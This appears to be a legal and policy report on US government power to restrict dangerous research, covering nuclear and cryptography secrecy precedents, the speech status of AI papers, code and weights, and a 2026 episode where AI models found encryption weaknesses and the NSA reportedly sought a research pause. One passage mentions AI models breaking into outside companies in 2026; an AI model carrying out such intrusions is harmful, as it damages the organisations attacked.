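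Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a security clearance, used public sources and interviews to work out how a hydrogen bomb operates. In 1979, *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, planned to publish his account. On 27 February, an editor sent a copy to the Department of Energy and asked it to check the technical details.

Officials phoned two days later and asked the magazine not to publish. They then offered to help rewrite the secret parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March. Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked the article the next day.

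The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which protects "Restricted Data". This includes all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons that the government has not declassified. James Goodale, who had been the New York Times' chief lawyer in the Pentagon Papers case, wrote that under this theory information is "born classified", so the government does not have to show that an official marked it secret or that anybody leaked it (Goodale (1979), in *‘Born Classified’*). The ordinary classification rules, by contrast, do not cover wholly private work. The Act also makes it a crime to disclose Restricted Data with reason to believe that doing so will injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and it lets the government ask a judge for an order to prevent the disclosure.

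Warren granted a longer ban on 26 March in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, 1979). He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, because building a bomb also requires a large industry and skilled scientists. But he found that it contained vital ideas that were not public, and that it could help a medium-sized country build a weapon faster. He saw no plausible reason why citizens needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

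He gave three reasons why the Pentagon Papers case was different:

- The Pentagon Papers were a history of events at least three years old.
- The government had shown little harm from them beyond possible embarrassment.
- Congress had passed a specific statute on nuclear secrets.

Warren also reasoned that wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, while wrongly letting it publish might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Before issuing the ban, he offered to appoint five mediators, including weapons scientists and journalists, but the two sides did not agree to this.

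The government probably did not meet Stewart's test, though Warren thought it had. A country that read the article would still have needed years to build a bomb, so the damage was neither immediate nor certain. The scale of the possible harm persuaded him. Government lawyers could make the same argument from scale about an AI system that might kill many people, but a court that took Stewart's words literally would reject it.

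The magazine soon asked Warren to lift the ban. According to a later ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, the magazine argued that other publications had already revealed the article's three key ideas, so the ban could no longer keep them from other countries. An investigator had also found detailed reports on bomb design on the open shelves of the government's library at Los Alamos. Warren refused to lift the ban. In September, a small Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California who had worked out much of the same information. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, the ban had lasted six months and nineteen days.

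No appeals court ruled on Warren's decision. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) notes that the decision does not bind other courts and that the Supreme Court has never decided whether Congress can make private research secret from the moment it is created. The Atomic Energy Act's rules remain in force and would cover a nuclear bomb design written by an AI model, since the definition of Restricted Data does not depend on who produced the information. Congress has passed no similar law for research on AI or hacking.

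### The NSA and the cryptographers

A few years earlier, the NSA had begun to worry about published research on codes. Until the 1970s it had done most serious American work on codes itself, in secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford published a way for two strangers to communicate securely without first exchanging a secret key. Researchers at MIT soon published RSA, a practical system based on this idea. Foreign governments could read both papers and use the ideas to protect their messages from the NSA.

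In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which publishes journals and runs conferences. He warned that publishing work on cryptography without a licence might break weapons export rules. Meyer did not mention that he worked for the NSA, but reporters found out. The agency said he had written on his own initiative, and a Senate committee later agreed.

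The letter still had an effect. MIT temporarily stopped mailing copies of the RSA paper to people who asked for it. Stanford's lawyers were less sure that they could defend students than professors, so Hellman presented his students' papers himself at a conference that October. Nobody was prosecuted. In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that requiring a licence for private researchers' ideas about cryptography was an unconstitutional prior restraint. Researchers did not learn this until about two years later.

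The NSA also tried a more direct method. After George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device, the NSA requested a secrecy order. The order, which he received in April 1978, threatened him with prison if he discussed the invention. His university protested publicly, and the government withdrew the order in June.

The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, then made his case publicly, which was unusual because the agency rarely acknowledged its own existence. In a January 1979 speech, he argued that unrestricted publication could damage both the agency's ability to read foreign messages and the security of American ones. He suggested that Congress might have to restrict a small core of technical information. Many academics answered that businesses and ordinary people needed good encryption too, and that open criticism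 was the best way to find weak codes.

The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a group of academics and an NSA lawyer to look for a compromise. In February 1981 the group recommended a voluntary review. Researchers would send the NSA their papers before publication, and the agency could ask for changes, but they could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, wrote a dissent arguing that even voluntary restraints would harm research.

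The review made relations less hostile, and Congress never passed the law Inman had suggested. But the review kept very little secret. The NSA objected to only a small share of the papers it saw, and the most important ideas were already public. Foreign researchers had no reason to take part, and Americans gradually stopped sending papers as the field grew. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle, one of Hellman's former students. Xerox agreed, but somebody gave a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

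The professors could ignore the NSA because most of them wanted nothing from it. When the agency offered to fund part of the work of Leonard Adleman, one of RSA's inventors, he objected, fearing it would then control what he published. The AI companies in the government's 2026 review depend on officials much more than the professors did.

### Secret patents

Davida's order came from the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which works in these steps:

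1. The Patent Office looks for applications that might affect national security and shows them to the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy or another agency that the President has designated.
2. If the head of the agency concludes that disclosure would harm national security, the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order and withhold the patent. The NSA acts through the Department of Defense.
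3. The order lasts for up to a year, and the agency can renew it each year without limit. Orders last longer during a war or a national emergency.
4. The inventor can appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

By the early 2020s, about 6,000 secrecy orders were in force. An inventor who knowingly breaks one can go to prison for up to two years, pay a fine of up to $10,000 and lose the right to a patent. The inventor can also claim compensation from the agency for losses caused by the order and for any government use of the invention. If they cannot agree on a sum, the agency can pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. But it is hard to prove what a secret product would have earned.

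The Act covers patent applications because a patent is a bargain in which the inventor gets a temporary monopoly and the government publishes the invention so that others can learn from it. The Act lets the government delay that publication. If researchers never apply for a patent, the Patent Office has no application to attach an order to.

Agencies can use the Act clumsily. In January 1987 the US Army obtained a secrecy order on a method of proving identity that Adi Shamir and two colleagues had invented in Israel and already described at conferences. The government withdrew the order within days after researchers complained. An AI company can avoid the Act by keeping its methods as trade secrets, as companies already do with most model weights.

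### Encryption code in court

Computer code made the free-speech question harder because people can read it and machines can run it. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle in the 1990s. The State Department required him to get an export licence before publishing the program or a paper about it, and he sued.

In 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled in *Bernstein* that Snuffle's source code was protected speech. It reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. The court then withdrew its opinion so that more of its judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the export rules in January 2000, before any rehearing. The withdrawn opinion is not binding precedent, though other courts often cite it.

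Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit ruled in his favour and went further than the Ninth had, holding that the First Amendment protects source code in general because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it also held that the government can regulate what code does if it has an important reason unrelated to suppressing ideas and does not restrict much more speech than necessary, a test called "intermediate scrutiny". The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules met that test.

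In February 2026, the Third Circuit ruled much more narrowly in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for 3D-printing guns, had challenged a New Jersey law that restricts such files. The court held that code is sometimes speech, but the publisher has to show that the particular use of the code communicates ideas. Courts should consider the type of code, its purpose, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, and what the code tells them. The company lost because its complaint had not explained these things.

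The ruling rejected *Junger*'s comparison between code and a musical score, because a score never performs a task by itself. The judges added that kicking someone in the shins is an excellent way to teach shin-kicking, but the First Amendment does not protect it. Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) have asked the U.S. Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates is protected without further proof. According to the Court's docket, New Jersey filed its reply on 25 November, and the Court had not yet decided whether to take the case.

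### Gag orders on companies

The government can more easily forbid a company to reveal something the company learned from the government. The FBI's national security letters, for example, usually come with such a ban. A senior FBI official can impose the ban by certifying that disclosure might endanger national security, interfere with an investigation or put someone in danger.

Nicholas Merrill, who ran a small internet company in New York, received a letter in 2004 and sued anonymously. In 2008 an appeals court held that the government must justify a gag order to a judge if the recipient objects. Congress wrote this rule into law in 2015 and required the FBI to set up periodic reviews of old orders. Merrill could not fully discuss his letter until late 2015. In 2017 the Ninth Circuit upheld the revised system even under "strict scrutiny", which requires a compelling reason and a narrowly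 drawn restriction.

Officials can also restrict publication by people who have agreed to keep secrets. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without letting the agency review it first, although he had promised to do so. In 1980 the Supreme Court made him give up his earnings from the book, even though the government did not claim that it contained classified information.

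An AI company and its engineers could face both kinds of restriction, but neither kind would stop the company from publicly reporting dangerous abilities it found in its own tests.

### AI research papers and source code

A research paper about AI has the strongest protection, because it plainly communicates ideas. Even the Justice Department accepted this about cryptography research in 1978. Mark and Scher, who support stronger controls on AI, also conclude that an order keeping AI research secret would be a classic prior restraint. To justify such an order, the government would have to show that publication would cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

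They wrote in September 2025 that AI had not yet caused the kind of destruction that could serve as evidence. The government could make a better case now, after AI models broke into outside companies in 2026. It could also argue that a hacking method is more immediately dangerous than the hydrogen bomb article, since an attacker needs only a computer. This argument would be strong against a paper with ready-to-use instructions for attacking hospitals through a software flaw that had no fix, but very weak against one that reported a model's test scores or explained a better way to train a model.

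A company may also choose to stay silent, as AI companies did about their encryption findings in 2026. That choice raises no First Amendment problem unless officials coerced the company, which *NRA v. Vullo* forbids.

Source code is nearly as well protected when researchers publish it to explain how they trained a model, because they write it in languages such as Python, which other engineers can read and criticise. The government's best argument is that the same code also builds the dangerous product. Under *Junger*, a court would then apply intermediate scrutiny, and the government might win if the code did something specific and harmful, such as taking over power stations. A ban on all code for training large models would probably fail because it would stop a great deal of harmless research.

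### Model weights

Model weights are much harder to defend as speech. *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) argues that they mainly instruct a machine. Even an expert cannot understand a model by reading its billions of numbers. Rozenshtein uses an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who observed that the best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand it over, but if that made the padlock speech, almost everything would be speech.

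People who want to publish weights have several replies:

- **Researchers use weights to share their work.** They can study published weights to learn why a model behaves as it does. In 2001 the Second Circuit presumed that even object code, which computers run, is protected when programmers share it with each other, though it still upheld a ban on the program in that case.
- **Weights resemble scientific data.** Few people can read raw readings from a seismograph either, but publishing them helps science.
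- **Publication can be a protest.** Someone might release weights to show opposition to government control of AI.

Rozenshtein accepts the last point in rare cases, but thinks the government could still win if it had an important reason unrelated to the message. He rejects the comparison with scientific data because people mostly use weights to run a model. Mark and Scher agree that weights are more like object code, but they overstate *Bernstein* when they say it denied object code protection. The judges expressed no opinion on whether object code is protected, as the Third Circuit pointed out.

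The court in *Junger* applied intermediate scrutiny to limits on publishing code, and the Third Circuit now requires proof that code is expressive before protecting it as speech. *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, overstates the protection when it claims that courts have consistently protected code and applied strict scrutiny to such limits.

Under the Third Circuit's approach, a university that shared a small model with other researchers could probably show that it was communicating ideas. A company that released a powerful model mainly so that people could use it would have a weaker claim. The government would still need a statute that lets it restrict the model's weights, and it would struggle to justify a ban if people could already download an equally capable model from China.

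### Access to a running model

Restricting access to a closed model raises a different question from forbidding publication, because customers never receive the model's code or weights. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represented Bernstein, argues that free expression requires access to software tools and that limits on AI models raise the same concerns as the old limits on encryption (EFF).

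The customer's rights are the best support for this view. A customer who uses a model to write a pamphlet is still speaking, and Mark and Scher expect courts to protect such text as an extension of the customer's speech. The First Amendment also protects listeners. In 1965 the Supreme Court upheld Americans' right to receive communist propaganda from abroad, even though the foreign authors could not claim First Amendment rights themselves. In 2011 it held that video games are protected too, and players value a game for what it expresses even though nobody reads its object code.

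The government can answer that running a model is a service, and it wants to control what the service does, such as breaking into networks, which is not speech. Courts are also unsure whether ordinary chatbot answers are speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

Both arguments are partly right, because people can use the same model to write essays and to attack computers. A rule that required a company to stop its model from helping with hacking would mostly regulate conduct, and a court would probably uphold it if Congress had authorised it. An order that shut off the whole model would also stop people from using it to write and learn, so the government would have to explain why a narrower restriction was not enough.

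The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic would face a further problem if the Constitution protects access to a model. When officials require a licence for speech, the Constitution generally demands safeguards. Mark and Scher list these as clear standards, a prompt decision, court review and a burden on the government to justify refusal. Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter gave no standards for granting a licence and no deadline for deciding. The government would argue that these safeguards did not apply because the order targeted the model's abilities, not anyone's message. That argument is reasonable when applied to hacking but weak when applied to a foreign student in Ohio who wanted help with an essay.

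## How did agencies handle the encryption weaknesses that AI found in 2026?

In 2026, AI companies privately told the US government that their models had found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. On 2 December, officials publicly urged a faster switch to newer encryption but did not say which older methods were weak. The warning was only advice, although earlier rules required government agencies to make the switch. According to several news reports, the NSA also asked three companies to pause research on breaking encryption, which the agency has neither confirmed nor denied. The warning prompted large technology companies to act within days, but most other people had to guess what to fix first.

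### The private reports

Banks, websites and messaging apps mostly rely on two kinds of encryption, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. To break either, an attacker has to solve a mathematical problem that appears to need an impractical amount of computing power. According to *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (Hurst, 2026), how hard such problems really are is still an open question.

A large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could break both kinds. In 2024 NIST therefore began publishing standards for post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics. Organisations need years to switch because engineers have to find and replace the old encryption in everything from web servers to military radios.

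VandeHei reported that the government and the leading AI companies had been discussing encryption privately since the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics of code-breaking. The companies had not broken any widely used encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

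OpenAI and Anthropic later gave their own account in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had "promptly" told the government about them and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when".

Anthropic handled another finding much more openly. On 30 November it published research on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the post-quantum standards. It had first shown the results to the government and to the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a new panel of outside cryptographers. The group pointed out that Anthropic's method would need far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical (Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). The warning the NSA issued two days later was about the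 unpublished findings, though many people wondered whether it was about this paper.

### The warnings of 2 December

The NSA advised the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, because AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use. It also warned that adversaries were already collecting encrypted information to read later (Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). This gives the military good reason to hurry even if nobody can break the encryption today, since a message intercepted now may still be sensitive in twenty years.

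The NSA issued technical guidance with the warning, telling operators to find and remove several encryption methods that are not approved for these systems, including some that websites and cryptocurrencies commonly use. It did not say that anyone had broken or weakened those methods. For equipment that operators could not yet upgrade, it suggested using larger versions of established algorithms as a stopgap (Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*).

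The same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director issued a joint statement for a wider audience. After consulting the companies, they concluded that recent AI advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to the encryption in question. In its own release, however, the NSA had referred to "a significant threat". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).

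The two texts are compatible, because the NSA was describing the AI discoveries together with the danger from quantum computers, and a threat can be significant without being immediate. Still, someone who read only one text could easily have misjudged how urgent the problem was.

Late that night, Apple, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Cloudflare, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle jointly urged organisations to adopt post-quantum encryption "as soon as possible". Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, wrote on X that officials had briefed his company, that the matter was "a big deal", and that people should assume it affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves. British officials also confirmed an undisclosed discovery but said it posed no immediate threat.

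### What NIST and the companies added

NIST writes the encryption standards for civilian government, and many private companies follow them. In a short statement late on 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's research and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. It told organisations to "aggressively accelerate" their planned move to those standards, starting with high-risk systems.

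Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, noticed that this reassurance seemed to cover only the lattice research that Anthropic had already published. In a critical essay, he wrote that NIST named no algorithm and did not appear to discuss the private findings (Soghoian 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*). NIST did promise a stricter timetable for retiring older encryption. As recently as October, it had settled on discouraging RSA and elliptic curves after 2030 (Ivezic 2026, *NIST IR 8547 Final*).

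OpenAI and Anthropic followed with a clearer statement on 5 December. They confirmed that the government's warning referred to their findings, and said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, had "always existed" and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Like the agencies, they said they saw no immediate threat to the public. But they also said they would move their own systems to post-quantum encryption by the first half of 2027, instead of taking several more years.

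### The request to pause research

The public learned of the pause in stages. The Information, a technology news site, reported on 30 November that OpenAI had recently paused work that might lead to breakthroughs in code-breaking. On 3 December the New York Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had paused at the NSA's request. On 6 December VandeHei reported for Axios that the administration had asked the companies to pause, but that it was unclear whether all of them had.

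Later that day, Reuters cited two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Anthropic had been waiting since October, according to one source, and Google had practically stopped in November (Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), reprinting Reuters).

The sources also said that the NSA had shown the companies proposals for longer-lasting restrictions:

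- People in the AI industry would need a US security clearance for sensitive cryptography work.
- The NSA would get a first look at any significant findings about breaking codes.
- Companies would limit their customers' ability to use AI to find weaknesses in encryption algorithms.

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules, which agency would enforce them or how widely they would apply. OpenAI and Anthropic have already started limiting what customers can do in this area.

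On 8 December, the NSA responded to the reports of a pause by saying that it was not slowing AI, according to the broadcaster Scripps (Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*). But it did not say whether it had asked companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*.

Both descriptions can be correct, because the NSA denied a broad claim but did not answer a specific question. The request very probably happened, since several news organisations reported it separately, though all of them relied on anonymous sources.

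Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came close to confirming it. He said in a podcast on 6 December that encryption was "a little bit of special case" because of the government's strong interest in it. He thought the government was right to decide how companies do such work and "who sees what when".

The law does not clearly let the government make that decision. Congress has made private research on nuclear weapons secret from the moment it is produced, but it has passed no such law for code-breaking. In the dispute of 1977–1981, academic cryptographers accepted only a voluntary review of their papers. The NSA would probably need a new statute to require clearances from private researchers who use no government secrets, and courts might strike that statute down as a prior restraint.

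VandeHei reported that one reason for the pause was that intelligence officials feared China might steal the companies' work and use it to break encryption. Theft is a serious risk because the companies are largely responsible for their own security. Soghoian replied that the effort would fail because foreign companies could do the same research, and there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math".

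One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, while some people estimate that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. The other source said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Industry leaders and independent experts also argued that limits on research would hurt national security (Geller (2026), in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*). In their joint statement, OpenAI and Anthropic pointed out that American laboratories are not the only ones, and that early discovery gives defenders time to act.

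A short pause is easier to defend than permanent restrictions. It gives companies time to secure what they have found while everyone else starts replacing old encryption. If the pause lasts much longer, foreign researchers may catch up, and American defenders may learn of the next weakness too late.

### Who was legally bound?

None of these steps created a new legal duty that the public knows of.

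| Date (2026) | Step | Legal power used | Who was newly bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| From summer | Companies report their findings to the NSA and CAISI | None; the reports were voluntary | Nobody |
| October and November | Companies reportedly pause research at the NSA's request | None made public | Nobody, as far as is known |
| 2 December | NSA advises owners, operators and vendors of national security systems | The NSA's role in protecting these systems, but only to give advice | Nobody |
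| 2 December | Joint statement by the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office | None needed for a public warning | Nobody |
| 2 December | Eight companies support the guidance | None | Nobody |
| 3 December | NIST urges a faster move | NIST's role in writing standards, but it changed no standard | Nobody |
| 5 December | OpenAI and Anthropic explain their findings | None | Nobody |
| 8 December | NSA replies to the reports of a pause | None | Nobody |

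Owners of national security systems already had a legal duty to switch before the warning, because these systems must follow CNSA 2.0, the NSA's list of approved encryption algorithms. The warning came just before the rules' 1 January 2027 deadline (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*), after which most new equipment for these systems must support post-quantum encryption. Vendors must therefore meet this requirement to sell such equipment to the government.

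Civilian agencies were also already required to switch to post-quantum encryption. In June President Trump signed Executive Order 14412 on protecting the country from advanced attacks on encryption. It made the White House budget office (OMB) and the National Cyber Director responsible for coordinating the federal switch, according to the House Republican Policy Committee (2026). The order gives agencies until 2035 to finish, with earlier deadlines for their most important systems. OMB's memorandum the same month, *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026), required agencies to start with their priorities, remove as much of the quantum risk as feasible by the end of 2030, and submit a plan within 120 days.

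The NSA's director could have sent agencies an emergency directive about their national security systems, and CISA could have issued a binding directive to civilian agencies. The documents of 2 December were neither, which was consistent with the official view that there was no immediate threat. If the director also sent a directive privately, nobody has published it.

Banks, hospitals, software companies and everyone else received only advice. A bank that ignores the advice breaks no rule in the 2 December documents, though its regulators or customers may ask why.

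### What officials and companies withheld

By 8 December neither the government nor the companies had published several basic facts about the weaknesses:

- **Which algorithms are affected.** Without this, a company that uses several kinds of encryption cannot tell which to replace first.
- **What an attack would cost.** If it takes a billion dollars' worth of computing, a shop has little to fear, but an embassy might. The companies have not even said publicly whether the findings only weaken the encryption or could break it completely, as Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, pointed out.
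- **When the companies found the weaknesses.** OpenAI and Anthropic said only "in recent months", so outsiders cannot judge how long officials waited before warning the public.
- **How the companies found them.** Outside cryptographers therefore cannot check the findings.

The case for secrecy is strongest for the methods, because attackers could use them directly. Naming an algorithm might also help attackers by showing them where to point their own AI models. Publishing the dates would help them very little, and would mainly show how quickly officials and companies had acted.

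VandeHei reported that the NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies had expected. The companies said they had stressed to officials the need to move quickly. Both accounts may be true, but nobody can check them without the dates.

### Was it right to disclose in stages?

The security community's first reaction supports the decision to warn early and give details later. Google and the software community Mozilla sped up their moves to post-quantum encryption. Hurst thought the public could know what to do without knowing exactly what the companies had found. Experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to switch quickly. So officials gave useful advice without publishing a method of attack.

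Some delay in publishing also makes more sense for encryption weaknesses than for most software flaws, because a software maker can often write a fix in weeks, while replacing encryption across the internet takes years. If the companies had published everything at once, attackers might have been able to use the findings long before most organisations could protect themselves.

But events that same week support Soghoian's criticism that the public and most experts had to work from "breadcrumbs". Prince soon retreated from his dramatic posts and told people to follow the NSA's guidelines. Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, called those guidelines "not very clear" and recommended four experts' attempts to interpret them. Rumours spread online that banks were days or weeks from disaster, and the price of bitcoin, which depends on encryption, fell sharply.

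Even specialists disagreed about what the NSA's guidance meant. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains widely used encryption software, took its list of algorithms as a sign that some common elliptic curves were much weaker than people had believed. Hurst was less sure, because the NSA had already preferred the larger alternatives in 2025. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, passed on an unnamed source's report that one common curve was "broken", but warned that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. The question remained unsettled, and a manager with no training in cryptography could hardly judge who was right.

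Soghoian mainly worried that panic would lead to rushed upgrades, which can shut down important systems. He cited the network fault that had recently grounded flights across the United States. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, also thought people were reading too much into the warnings, and called the switch a long-term priority, not an emergency. Joyce's advice was sensible, but organisations would have found it easier to follow if officials had explained roughly how expensive an attack would be.

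Secrecy also silenced many people who might have calmed the public. Soghoian understood that the outsiders who knew about the findings had promised to keep them secret and might lose access to further information if they spoke. As a result, the most useful technical information came from the NSA. Many cryptographers distrust the agency, partly because documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed it had secretly weakened encryption standards.

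The NSA also breaks codes, so Soghoian asked whether it had already known about the weaknesses and kept them for its own use. There is no public evidence that it had. He doubted that the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, the government's review of software flaws, applies to weaknesses in mathematics, and he wanted people outside the national security agencies to have a say in whether to disclose such weaknesses.

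The lattice research shows that openness can work well. Outside cryptographers examined it before publication and could explain why it did not threaten encryption in use. But publishing it carried little risk because the method was far from practical. The unpublished findings may be more dangerous, so OpenAI and Anthropic had a good reason to treat them differently.

On balance, officials were right to warn early and to hold back the methods, but they withheld too much else. They could have given a rough range for the cost of an attack, or said which uses of the old encryption to replace first. They could also have set a date for publishing more, as security researchers normally do when they keep a software flaw secret.

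## What can Congress, the courts and the public find out?

Congress's intelligence committees can learn the most about a private request to an AI company, but they usually cannot publish what they learn. Judges can publish more and can stop an unlawful action, but only if someone with a right to sue finds out about it. Anyone can ask for government records, though agencies may withhold many of the important ones. In October 2026 the White House's cyber office withheld every record it found about the review of new AI models. Laws in California and New York require developers to report some dangerous incidents, but not what federal officials have asked them to do.

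| Who is looking | What they can see | What they can publish | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence committees | Secret programmes, if agencies report them | Secrets, after a vote that the President can contest | Nothing directly, but they can propose laws and spending limits |
| Inspectors general | Nearly all of their own agency's records | Unclassified findings | Nothing; they make recommendations |
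| Federal judges | Evidence in a case, unless it is privileged | Most rulings and filings | An unlawful government action |
| People who request records | Records that no exemption covers | Anything they receive | Nothing |
| California and New York officials | Developers' incident reports | Yearly summaries | Not a model's release; they can seek fines for breaking the reporting rules |

### What agencies must tell Congress

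Under 50 U.S.C. 3091, the President must keep the House and Senate intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of US intelligence activities, including significant ones that agencies are still planning. The next section puts a similar duty on the heads of the agencies and requires them to provide the information the committees request. It gives them some room to withhold details to protect sources, methods and "other exceptionally sensitive matters".

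The President may sometimes limit a briefing to eight members of Congress: the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the senior member from each party on each intelligence committee. The statute allows this only for covert actions, in which the government secretly tries to influence conditions abroad, and only in extraordinary circumstances. A request to an American company about an American product would rarely fit that definition. But after 2001, the Bush administration briefed only a handful of leaders about warrantless surveillance, even though it was not a covert action.

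It is unclear whether a private request to an AI company is an intelligence activity. The statute says the term includes covert action but does not fully define it. Executive Order 12333 defines it as anything the order allows intelligence agencies to do, which for the NSA includes protecting national security systems. On that reading, the NSA would have to tell the committees if it asked a company to delay a model. Government lawyers could answer that the agency was giving safety advice under Executive Order 14409, not doing intelligence work.

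The case for reporting is stronger when intelligence prompted the request. The NSA reportedly asked for the pause in encryption research partly because officials feared Chinese theft, so the committees should at least have heard about that threat. But if a Commerce Department official made the same request for commercial or safety reasons, the duty to report would probably not apply, because the department's export office is not an intelligence agency. The administration can therefore affect what Congress learns by choosing which agency makes the request.

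Committee members who learn a secret have few ways to make it public. The Senate committee can vote to publish classified information, but if the President objects, the full Senate has to decide. A single member can also reveal a secret during official proceedings. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee meeting. The Constitution protected him from prosecution for it, as the Supreme Court later confirmed, but his colleagues could still have disciplined him.

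### Senator Warner's statement

On 11 June 2026 the Senate Banking Committee held an open hearing called "AI and the American Dream", which PBS streamed online (Huamani (2026), in *Senate Banking Committee holds hearing on artificial intelligence*). Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, sits on the committee and is vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee. While arguing for mandatory tests before release, he said that Anthropic's Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours", and that he had heard this from General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and US Cyber Command.

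None of the witnesses could confirm it. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Letter to Chairman Tim Scott re AI Hearing*, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, had already complained that no administration officials would testify and asked for a second hearing with the Treasury and Commerce secretaries. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The unnamed official spoke to the AP on 23 June, twelve days after the hearing.

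The official's account supports only part of Warner's, because finding a weakness is different from using it to break in. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* reported that US officials made this distinction themselves, describing Mythos as finding flaws quickly, not exploiting them. It also reported that the NSA had confirmed the result, which is hard to reconcile with the agency's refusal to comment.

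The story became less accurate as it spread. The Economist quoted Warner, and social media users turned the quotation into "NSA confirms a breach", as Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* explained. The NSA had reportedly used the model to test its own networks, so no outsider had got in. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, said he should have added caveats. He thought the result must have depended on other tools and "very particular conditions".

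Warner was probably right that the model did alarmingly well. But outsiders cannot tell which systems the NSA tested, whether the model started inside the networks, or how much human experts helped. Reports also differ on which version was used. TechRadar named Mythos Preview, an earlier model, while Straight Arrow described the model as Anthropic's latest.

These details mattered because the Commerce Department forced Mythos 5 offline the next day. The NSA's results might have been good evidence for that order, or they might have shown how useful the model was to defenders. Warner's committee could ask for the results, but everyone else had only one sentence about them, from a senator who was using it to argue for a new law.

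### Letters without public answers

Warner and four other Democratic senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Chris Coons, Mark Kelly and Adam Schiff, also asked the administration to explain its standards for restricting AI models. The Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) announced their letter on 4 August, the same day officials went through the unpublished review framework with more than ten companies. Staff at some of those companies therefore probably knew more about the rules than Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, did.

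The senators asked how officials decide that a model is dangerous enough to restrict, and which laws they would use. They requested an unclassified reply within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary, according to the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). This was sensible, because officials could have explained the legal basis publicly and kept the technical tests secret.

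The 30 days ended in early September, and no reply has become public. On 6 October, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reported that two Democratic senators had written to ask how much the industry had influenced the framework. Officials can ignore such letters fairly safely because senators in the minority normally need the majority's help to issue a subpoena, and Republicans chaired the Senate's committees.

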